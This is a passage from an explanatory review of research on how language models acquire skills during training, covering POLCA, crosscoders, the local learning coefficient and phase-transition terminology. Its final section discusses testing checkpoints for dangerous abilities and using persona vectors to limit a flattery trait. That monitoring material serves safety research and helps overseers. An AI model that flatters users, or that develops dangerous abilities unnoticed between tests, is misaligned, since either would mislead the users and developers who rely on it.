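With the fairer comparison, most of the effect disappears, and both remaining differences are small enough to be due to chance. Much of the apparent curriculum may simply reflect the same tasks being hard for different models. The reanalysis covers only four models, so it can't rule out a real dependence. It also doesn't challenge the finding that models learn in broadly the same order.

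Some of the composite tasks were also poorly suited to the question. For example, reversing a single letter after putting it in lower case changes nothing. In other cases, the format of the answer seems to have mattered more than the skill. At one checkpoint, a model scored 81 percent on a task that combined finding a first letter with capitalising, but only 7 percent on finding the first letter alone. An exact-match score can make a model seem to learn a composite skill before one of its parts.

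### One drop, several skills

Even a sharp drop in the loss on a single token may not correspond to a single concept. In the sentence "the key to the cabinet is rusty", a model can learn to predict "is" from the singular noun just before it, without knowing that the subject is "key". This shortcut fails only when the two nouns differ in number, as in "the key to the cabinets is rusty". *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025) splits a grammar test into such cases and follows each through training. Models went through distinct phases, some of which fit simple rules based on the previous one or two tokens, while the overall score improved more gradually. The loss on "is" could therefore fall once when the model learns a shortcut and again when it learns the grammar. If the two falls overlapped, a single sigmoid fitted to the loss would merge them into one learning time.

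A smoothly falling average loss can also hide temporary failures, which a theory of steadily accumulating skills does not predict. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tracked a Pythia model with 160 million parameters on a task that Baherwani and colleagues also used, completing a sentence about two people with the right name. The model's accuracy fell below chance and then recovered, while its average loss on ordinary text fell at every checkpoint tested, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.80 at step 5,000.

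Tracking the loss on individual tokens can still miss sudden changes, because several changes may affect the same token at once. *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* split the loss by direction in weight space and found sudden changes at points where even the per-token loss was smooth.

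## Methods for finding changes that the loss curve hides

In most of the studies described so far, researchers chose an ability, such as copying a phrase or making a verb agree with its subject, and looked for the point in training when a network gained it. This approach finds only abilities that someone has thought to test. Several teams now look first for sudden changes anywhere in a training run, and then try to work out what the network learned.

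### Splitting the loss by direction

Sara Kangaslahti, Elan Rosenfeld and Naomi Saphra developed one such method in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*. They call it POLCA, short for Projection Oriented Loss Change Allocation. It extends the 2019 technique of Lan and colleagues, which multiplies each weight's movement by the slope of the loss. POLCA uses directions that can combine all the weights, and it treats every example separately:

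1. At regular intervals in training, the researchers find the direction in which the average loss curves most sharply, leaving out directions they have already chosen. They discard a direction if movement along it raised the average loss over the whole run, because the weights may only be bouncing back and forth there.
2. For each example, they estimate how much of the change in loss between two checkpoints came from movement along each direction.
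3. They add up these changes over training, which gives each example one curve per direction. A clustering program then groups examples with similar curves. It handles each direction separately, so one example can belong to several groups.

The estimate in the second step is

change in loss ≈ slope × distance + ½ × curvature × distance²

where the slope and curvature are those of the example's own loss along the direction. If the slope is −2, the curvature is 4 and the weights move by 0.1, the loss changes by −0.2 + 0.02 = −0.18. If movement along another direction raises the same example's loss by 0.15, its ordinary loss falls by only 0.03, which hides two much larger changes.

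The researchers tested POLCA on a transformer with 9 million parameters that learned to add three-digit numbers. The loss falls at different times for different digits of the answer, so clustering the ordinary loss curves is enough to separate the digits. Carrying is harder to detect. In 128 + 345, the last digits add to 13, so the network has to carry a 1 into the tens. The table shows how well several methods isolated the digits that need a carry. A "late break" means a cluster's curves accelerated most, on average, after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off.

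| Curves clustered | Share of carries in the purest cluster | Share of clusters with a late break |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.514 | 0 |
| Loss split by single weights | 0.792 | 0.019 |
| POLCA with random directions | 0.902 | 0.031 |
| POLCA with high-curvature directions | 0.973 | 0.355 |

If the digits are random, 45 percent of tens digits and 49.5 percent of hundreds digits involve a carry, so the ordinary loss did little better than chance. The purest POLCA cluster also held about 74 percent of the carries, excluding those the program had set aside as outliers.

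However, random directions reached 0.902, so whether the loss is split matters more for finding carries than which directions are used. POLCA also clusters the examples separately for each of up to 50 directions, which gives it many more chances to produce a pure cluster than a single clustering of the ordinary loss.

The choice of directions matters much more for late breaks, which were about 11 times as common with high-curvature directions as with random ones. These figures come from Chen and colleagues' break formula, so they show that many curves changed fastest after the average loss had levelled off, but not that those changes were abrupt, although some look abrupt in the plots.

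The researchers then applied POLCA to a three-layer model with 40 million parameters, which they trained on English Wikipedia for 14,000 steps. They started with 30 directions and kept 26. A program labelled each cluster by the parts of speech of the predicted token and the three tokens before it, and counted a label as simple if one or two parts of speech covered at least 70 percent of the cluster. Of the 26 directions, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple label. They then refined the labels by hand, using each cluster's most frequent tokens and the ten examples nearest its centre.

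One cluster was the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Along another direction, two clusters moved in opposite ways. One contained noun phrases that rename the noun before them, as in "Paris, the capital", and the other contained phrases that look similar, such as items in a list. Clustering the ordinary loss curves found only a simpler skill, continuing a noun that spans several tokens.

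The English results are harder to judge than the arithmetic ones because nobody has a list of the skills the model learned. The researchers acknowledge that their hand-refined labels are difficult to verify. It would help to know how often a simple label fits a random group of tokens. A label based on four tokens also can't describe a skill that depends on more distant text. The researchers note that one direction may mix several concepts, and that the best choice of directions is an open question. Both of their models are small. For larger models, the curvature would take much more compute to calculate, and there would probably be fewer saved checkpoints, which would make the curves coarser.

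### Following features across checkpoints

Other researchers track changes in a network's features, recurring patterns in its internal activity that often correspond to something recognisable, such as the name of a month. They train a second, smaller network to build a dictionary of features, so that adding up a few entries approximately reproduces the activity at any moment. A crosscoder is a dictionary that covers several checkpoints at once:

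activity at checkpoint t ≈ sum over features of (strength of the feature × its vector at checkpoint t)

For a given piece of text, each feature has the same strength at every checkpoint, but its vector can differ. If the vector is almost zero at one checkpoint and long at the next, the feature probably formed between them. Researchers don't have to name a concept in advance, but they still have to interpret the features afterwards.

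According to *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026), Ge and colleagues took this approach in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (2025). *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) describes crosscoders for pairs and triplets of checkpoints from models such as Pythia. Early on, many features detected particular tokens. One responded to the ending "-ans", as in "vans", and was most important at the earliest of three checkpoints. Later features covered groups of words, such as nouns formed from verbs. Features continued to become more abstract after the model's accuracy levelled off, much as the verb-agreement mechanism that Yao and colleagues studied kept changing.

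The crosscoder's dictionaries only approximate a model's activity. Replacing the activity with the crosscoder's reconstruction usually raised the loss by less than 0.2, which means the typical probability of the correct token fell by less than about 18 percent. When the checkpoints were far apart in training, the loss rose by about 0.35 and more of the dictionary went unused. Comparing two or three checkpoints also can't show how quickly a feature formed.

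Wang and colleagues measured how strongly the loss depends on the part of a network's activity that represents a named concept, which neither accuracy nor a dictionary shows directly. They trained probes to find the directions that encode 12 properties of words and text, such as a word's part of speech. At each checkpoint, they calculated how much of the loss gradient lay along those directions. By chance, 15 directions out of 1,024 would capture about 1.5 percent of the squared gradient, and capturing four times as much gives a score of log₂ 4 = 2. They then subtracted the score of a control probe trained on random labels and called the result Concept Energy.

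The study followed two Pythia models through 19 checkpoints. Concept Energy first peaked before the probe's steepest improvement for 11 of the 12 concepts in the 410-million-parameter model and for nine in the billion-parameter model. But using the first peak favours early dates. The counts fell to eight and seven with the highest peak, and to four in both models with the point at which half of the total Concept Energy had accumulated. The evidence that the loss responds to a concept before a probe can read it is therefore fairly weak.

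A more robust result is that about 45 percent of the curves, each for one concept in one layer, had more than one peak. The loss can become sensitive to a concept, then less sensitive, then more sensitive again, sometimes after the probe's score has stopped improving. This fits poorly with the idea that a network learns each concept in a single event. Wang and colleagues warn that Concept Energy doesn't show whether the model uses the concept.

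### The local learning coefficient

A third family of methods ignores individual examples and features, and measures the shape of the loss landscape around the network's current weights. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics founded by Sumio Watanabe. The central quantity is the local learning coefficient, λ, which describes how precisely the weights have to be set. Consider all the nearby weights whose loss exceeds that of the solution by no more than a small amount ε. As ε shrinks, the volume they occupy shrinks roughly as

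volume ∝ ε^λ

A small λ means the volume shrinks slowly as ε decreases, so many nearby settings work almost equally well. For a network with a single weight w and a loss of w², the range of weights with loss below ε is 2ε^(1/2) wide, so λ is ½. If the loss is w⁴, which is flatter at the bottom, the width is 2ε^(1/4) and λ is ¼. Reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.0001 shrinks the first range from 0.2 to 0.02, but the second only from 0.63 to 0.2.

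Järviniemi (2024), in *Dialogue introduction to Singular Learning Theory*, explains that if the loss formed an ordinary bowl in d dimensions, λ would be d/2. The weights of a neural network can usually change in many directions without affecting the output, which makes λ smaller. λ can therefore also serve as a measure of the solution's complexity.

The coefficient matters because of its role in Bayesian learning, an idealised procedure that considers every possible setting of the weights and gives more probability to those that predict the data well. After n examples, the probability of a region around a solution is proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy:

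F ≈ n × loss + λ × log n

A region can have a low free energy because its loss is low or because its λ is low. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 5, while a more accurate one has a loss of 0.49 and a λ of 20. Ignoring smaller terms, the odds after 14,000 examples favour the simple solution by about 25 to 1. After 15,000 examples, only 7 percent more, they favour the accurate one by about 300 to 1, even though neither solution has changed.

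Gradient descent doesn't compare all possible weights, and barriers in the loss landscape can keep it from reaching a better solution. In one small network that Järviniemi describes, researchers saw sharp drops in loss together with sharp changes in λ. Bayesian learning went through corresponding transitions, as well as others that gradient descent missed. The researchers conjectured that every transition in gradient descent has a Bayesian counterpart, but this is still a hypothesis.

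### Stages in two small transformers

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used λ to divide training into stages. The researchers estimated λ by moving the weights randomly near a checkpoint and measuring how much the loss rose on average. If many nearby settings work well, the loss rises little and the estimate is low. Strictly, λ is defined only at a local minimum, which a network in training hasn't reached, but the estimates were stable when the weights stayed close enough to the checkpoint.

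They placed a boundary wherever the λ curve levelled off, and then looked for changes in the network during each stage. Their language model had two attention layers and about 3 million parameters:

| Steps | What the model learned |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | to predict the next token from the current one |
| 900 to 6,500 | to use token positions and continue common phrases of three or four tokens |
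| 6,500 to 8,500 | to attend to the previous token |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | to copy with induction heads |
| after 17,000 | no major change found |

The heads that would later do the copying began to exchange information in the second stage, before the model's output or attention patterns showed any sign of copying. In the third stage, λ fell, so the model became simpler by this measure while part of a new mechanism was forming.

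Hoogland and colleagues also trained a transformer with about 50,000 parameters to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned the best prediction that ignores the examples, and then learned to use them. In two later stages, between steps 40,000 and 320,000, λ fell substantially. The network kept improving on typical inputs, but its predictions for unusually large ones got worse. An ordinary test loss is measured on typical inputs, so it would show only the improvement. Many weights in the network's final layers had shrunk to zero, which may explain part of the fall in λ.

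These stages are evidence that λ responds to real changes in a network, and similar stages appeared in runs with other seeds. The evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not manipulate λ to see whether the network's development changed. They also chose what to measure after finding the stages, so the objection to progress measures chosen after the fact applies here too. Existing theory doesn't fully explain the stages in which λ falls, because in the usual examples of Bayesian transitions the solution becomes more complex.

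### What physicists mean by a phase transition

Researchers often call the changes described here phase transitions. In physics, a phase transition occurs at a critical value of a control parameter, such as temperature, where the free energy or one of its derivatives stops varying smoothly. In a first-order transition, the first derivative jumps, as when water boils, and both phases can exist side by side. In a continuous transition, only higher derivatives change abruptly, as when a magnet gradually loses its magnetism while being heated to a critical temperature. Strictly, the break in smoothness exists only in an infinitely large system. In a finite system, the change is steep but smooth, and it becomes steeper as the system grows.

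A steep drop on a training curve doesn't meet this definition by itself. The definition describes systems in equilibrium, whereas a network in training is still changing. The number of training steps is also an unusual control parameter. Singular learning theory uses the number of examples instead. The two are close when the network sees each example only once, but they aren't the same, because the theory's Bayesian procedure always finds the preferred region, while gradient descent can reach it late.

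The definition does fit some networks. In Biehl and colleagues' committee machine, the jump that occurs as the amount of data grows is a first-order transition, and the unspecialised solution can persist beyond the transition point, much as pure water can stay liquid above its boiling point. Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel made a similar case for grokking in *Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (2023). In their theory, the network after grokking resembles a mixture of two phases, and its internal representations differ sharply from those it had before. Their work supports using the term for the two-layer networks they analysed, but not for every delayed improvement in test accuracy.

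*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to Pythia, a full language model with 1.4 billion parameters, with the training step as the control parameter. Two numbers describe a document's internal representation at each layer. One measures how easily the document's tokens can be told apart from those of other documents. The other counts the directions in which its tokens vary, so equal variation in 100 directions gives a value of 100. These two numbers trace a path as the document passes through the layers.

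In eight trained models from five families, the paths entered a small central region and stayed there. In most of 156 untrained networks, they drifted towards one of two extremes, where either the tokens of a document become nearly identical or different documents become hard to tell apart. During Pythia's training, the paths near the central region began to converge.

Paths through a network's layers can switch from not converging to converging at an exact training step even if nothing in the network changes abruptly. Suppose each layer multiplies small differences between paths by 1.02 early in training and by 0.98 later. Over 40 layers, the differences more than double early in training and shrink by more than half later. The long-run behaviour reverses when the multiplier falls below 1, even if it falls slowly. Song and colleagues also drew the boundary between their phases from measurements,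 not from a free energy. Their result is useful for distinguishing trained from untrained networks, but it doesn't show that a model acquires individual concepts in phase transitions.

### Abrupt learning without a change of regime

A looser definition would count any bifurcation, a point at which a system gains or loses a resting state or a resting state changes its stability. Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025), in *A ghost mechanism*, showed that abrupt learning doesn't require even this. Their simplest model has a single state x, which starts at 0 and changes over time at the rate

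rate of change of x = x² + r

The only number to learn is r. The task is to output 0 until time T and 1 afterwards, and the output switches when x becomes very large. If r is negative, x approaches a resting state and the output never switches. If r is positive, there is no resting state, and x goes to infinity at time π/(2√r). The best value, r* = π²/(4T²), is slightly above the bifurcation at r = 0. With this value, x stays near 0 for a long time, as if there were a resting state there, which physicists call a ghost.

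With T = 100, the loss is the difference between 100 and the time of the switch. Starting from r = 10r*, gradient descent with a small learning rate proceeds as follows:

| Share of training time | r | Time of switch | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10r* | 32 | 68 |
| 90% | 4r* | 50 | 50 |
| 98.5% | 2r* | 71 | 29 |
| 100% | r* | 100 | 0 |

Almost three quarters of the improvement comes in the last tenth of training. The loss is about 32 times as steep at r* as at the start, so learning accelerates until it reaches the solution. Throughout, r stays positive and the system never gains a resting state. If the learning rate is too high, r can overshoot to a region where the gradient vanishes and learning stops.

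Dinc and colleagues found the same pattern in a recurrent network, which feeds its activity back into itself at each moment. They restricted the connections among its 100 neurons so that a single number could describe the network's activity. The network had one resting state throughout training, and a ghost formed before the sharp drop in loss. When they lifted the restriction but kept the task the same, the loss fell more gradually, although networks needed fewer passes through the data overall. How suddenly the loss dropped therefore depended partly on how restricted the connections were.

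### How long does a transition last?

Critics of the term also point to how long these changes take. Many transitions seem to take up more than about 5 percent of training when steps are plotted on a logarithmic axis, which is hardly instantaneous. In Hoogland and colleagues' model, the copying stage lasts from step 8,500 to step 17,000, which is 7 percent of a logarithmic axis running from step 1 to step 17,000. In Power and colleagues' best-known grokking run, test accuracy rises within the last sixth of the axis. The drop in BERT's loss was quicker, covering only 3 percent of the axis for a million-step run.

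These percentages depend on where the axis starts. If it began at step 100, the BERT drop would cover 4.4 percent of the axis and the grokking interval 25 percent. The percentages can show that a change was spread out, but they don't give a natural cutoff between a transition and ordinary learning.

A related objection is that large models may go through so many small transitions that their learning looks continuous overall, and finding the transitions would then reveal little. Critics add that several mechanisms developing in sequence would produce the same stages. For example, an induction head needs a previous-token head, so copying would be expected to appear late and improve quickly even without an explanation based on free energy. Testing the abilities of these small transformers directly at each checkpoint could have revealed the same stages.

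Proponents reply that transitions come in many sizes and that it is sensible to study the largest first. They expect most transitions to take relatively few steps. Hoogland and colleagues accept that changes in larger models may be more gradual, and that only large-scale changes are likely to appear in the λ of the whole network. Researchers can look for smaller changes by measuring λ for one part of the network, such as a single attention head, or for one kind of data. Hoogland and colleagues also stress that λ can indicate a change before anyone knows what to look for, whereas the progress measures for modular addition require some knowledge of the solution. Proponents regard the falls in λ as a good example of this, since it would have been hard to know in advance which internal measurements would reveal the accompanying changes.

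The reply is a good reason to use λ to detect changes, but it doesn't settle what to call them. The case for "phase transition" would be stronger if researchers identified the control parameter and showed that the change becomes sharper in larger networks, as the physical definition requires. The studies of POLCA and of λ in small transformers don't include such a test, so "breakthrough" or "stage" describes their results more accurately.

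### Safety tests at selected checkpoints

Developers who test a model for dangerous abilities during training have to choose which checkpoints to test. If an ability grows slowly, a series of tests gives some warning. If it appears within a few hundred steps and the tests are 10,000 steps apart, one test may show nothing and the next may show the complete ability, even if the loss curve is smooth between them. By then, the model will have had the ability for about 5,000 steps on average.

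The timing matters less for abilities that last, since tests of the finished model can still find them. It matters more if a developer uses an early checkpoint for real work, or relies on its test results to skip later tests. The content of the tests can matter as much as their frequency. The linear-rule transformer got worse on unusual inputs while it improved on typical ones, so testing more often on typical inputs would not have revealed the problem.

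Internal measurements might give earlier warning. In the smaller Pythia model that Wang and colleagues studied, a probe's ability to read whether the next verb should be singular or plural improved fastest at around step 300, while the model's own accuracy on subject–verb agreement improved fastest at around step 1,400. But this result covers one grammatical ability in one model, with checkpoints about a factor of two apart. Probes can also give false alarms by detecting information that the model never uses.

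Barez and colleagues propose a procedure for acting on such measurements. Developers would choose a quantity, decide in advance what range is acceptable, and track it across checkpoints. If the quantity left that range, they would change the data or the training method, or return to an earlier checkpoint, and then test whether the problem came back. Researchers have demonstrated individual steps, but no published system carries out the whole procedure at scale.

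The closest example comes from fine-tuning, which is further training of an already trained model. Researchers can use a description of a trait, such as flattering the user, to find a matching direction in the model's internal activity, called a persona vector. How far the activity shifts along this vector during fine-tuning correlates strongly with how much the trait changes. Pushing the activity along the vector during fine-tuning limits how much the model acquires the trait.

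Persona vectors work only for traits that someone has thought to describe. POLCA, crosscoders and λ could in principle point to changes that nobody has named, and so help developers decide which checkpoints to test further. The changes they have found so far involve skills such as grammar, carrying digits and repeating phrases, mostly in models far smaller than commercial ones. Dangerous abilities in large models could plausibly also develop unnoticed between tests, but these studies do not measure how often that happens.
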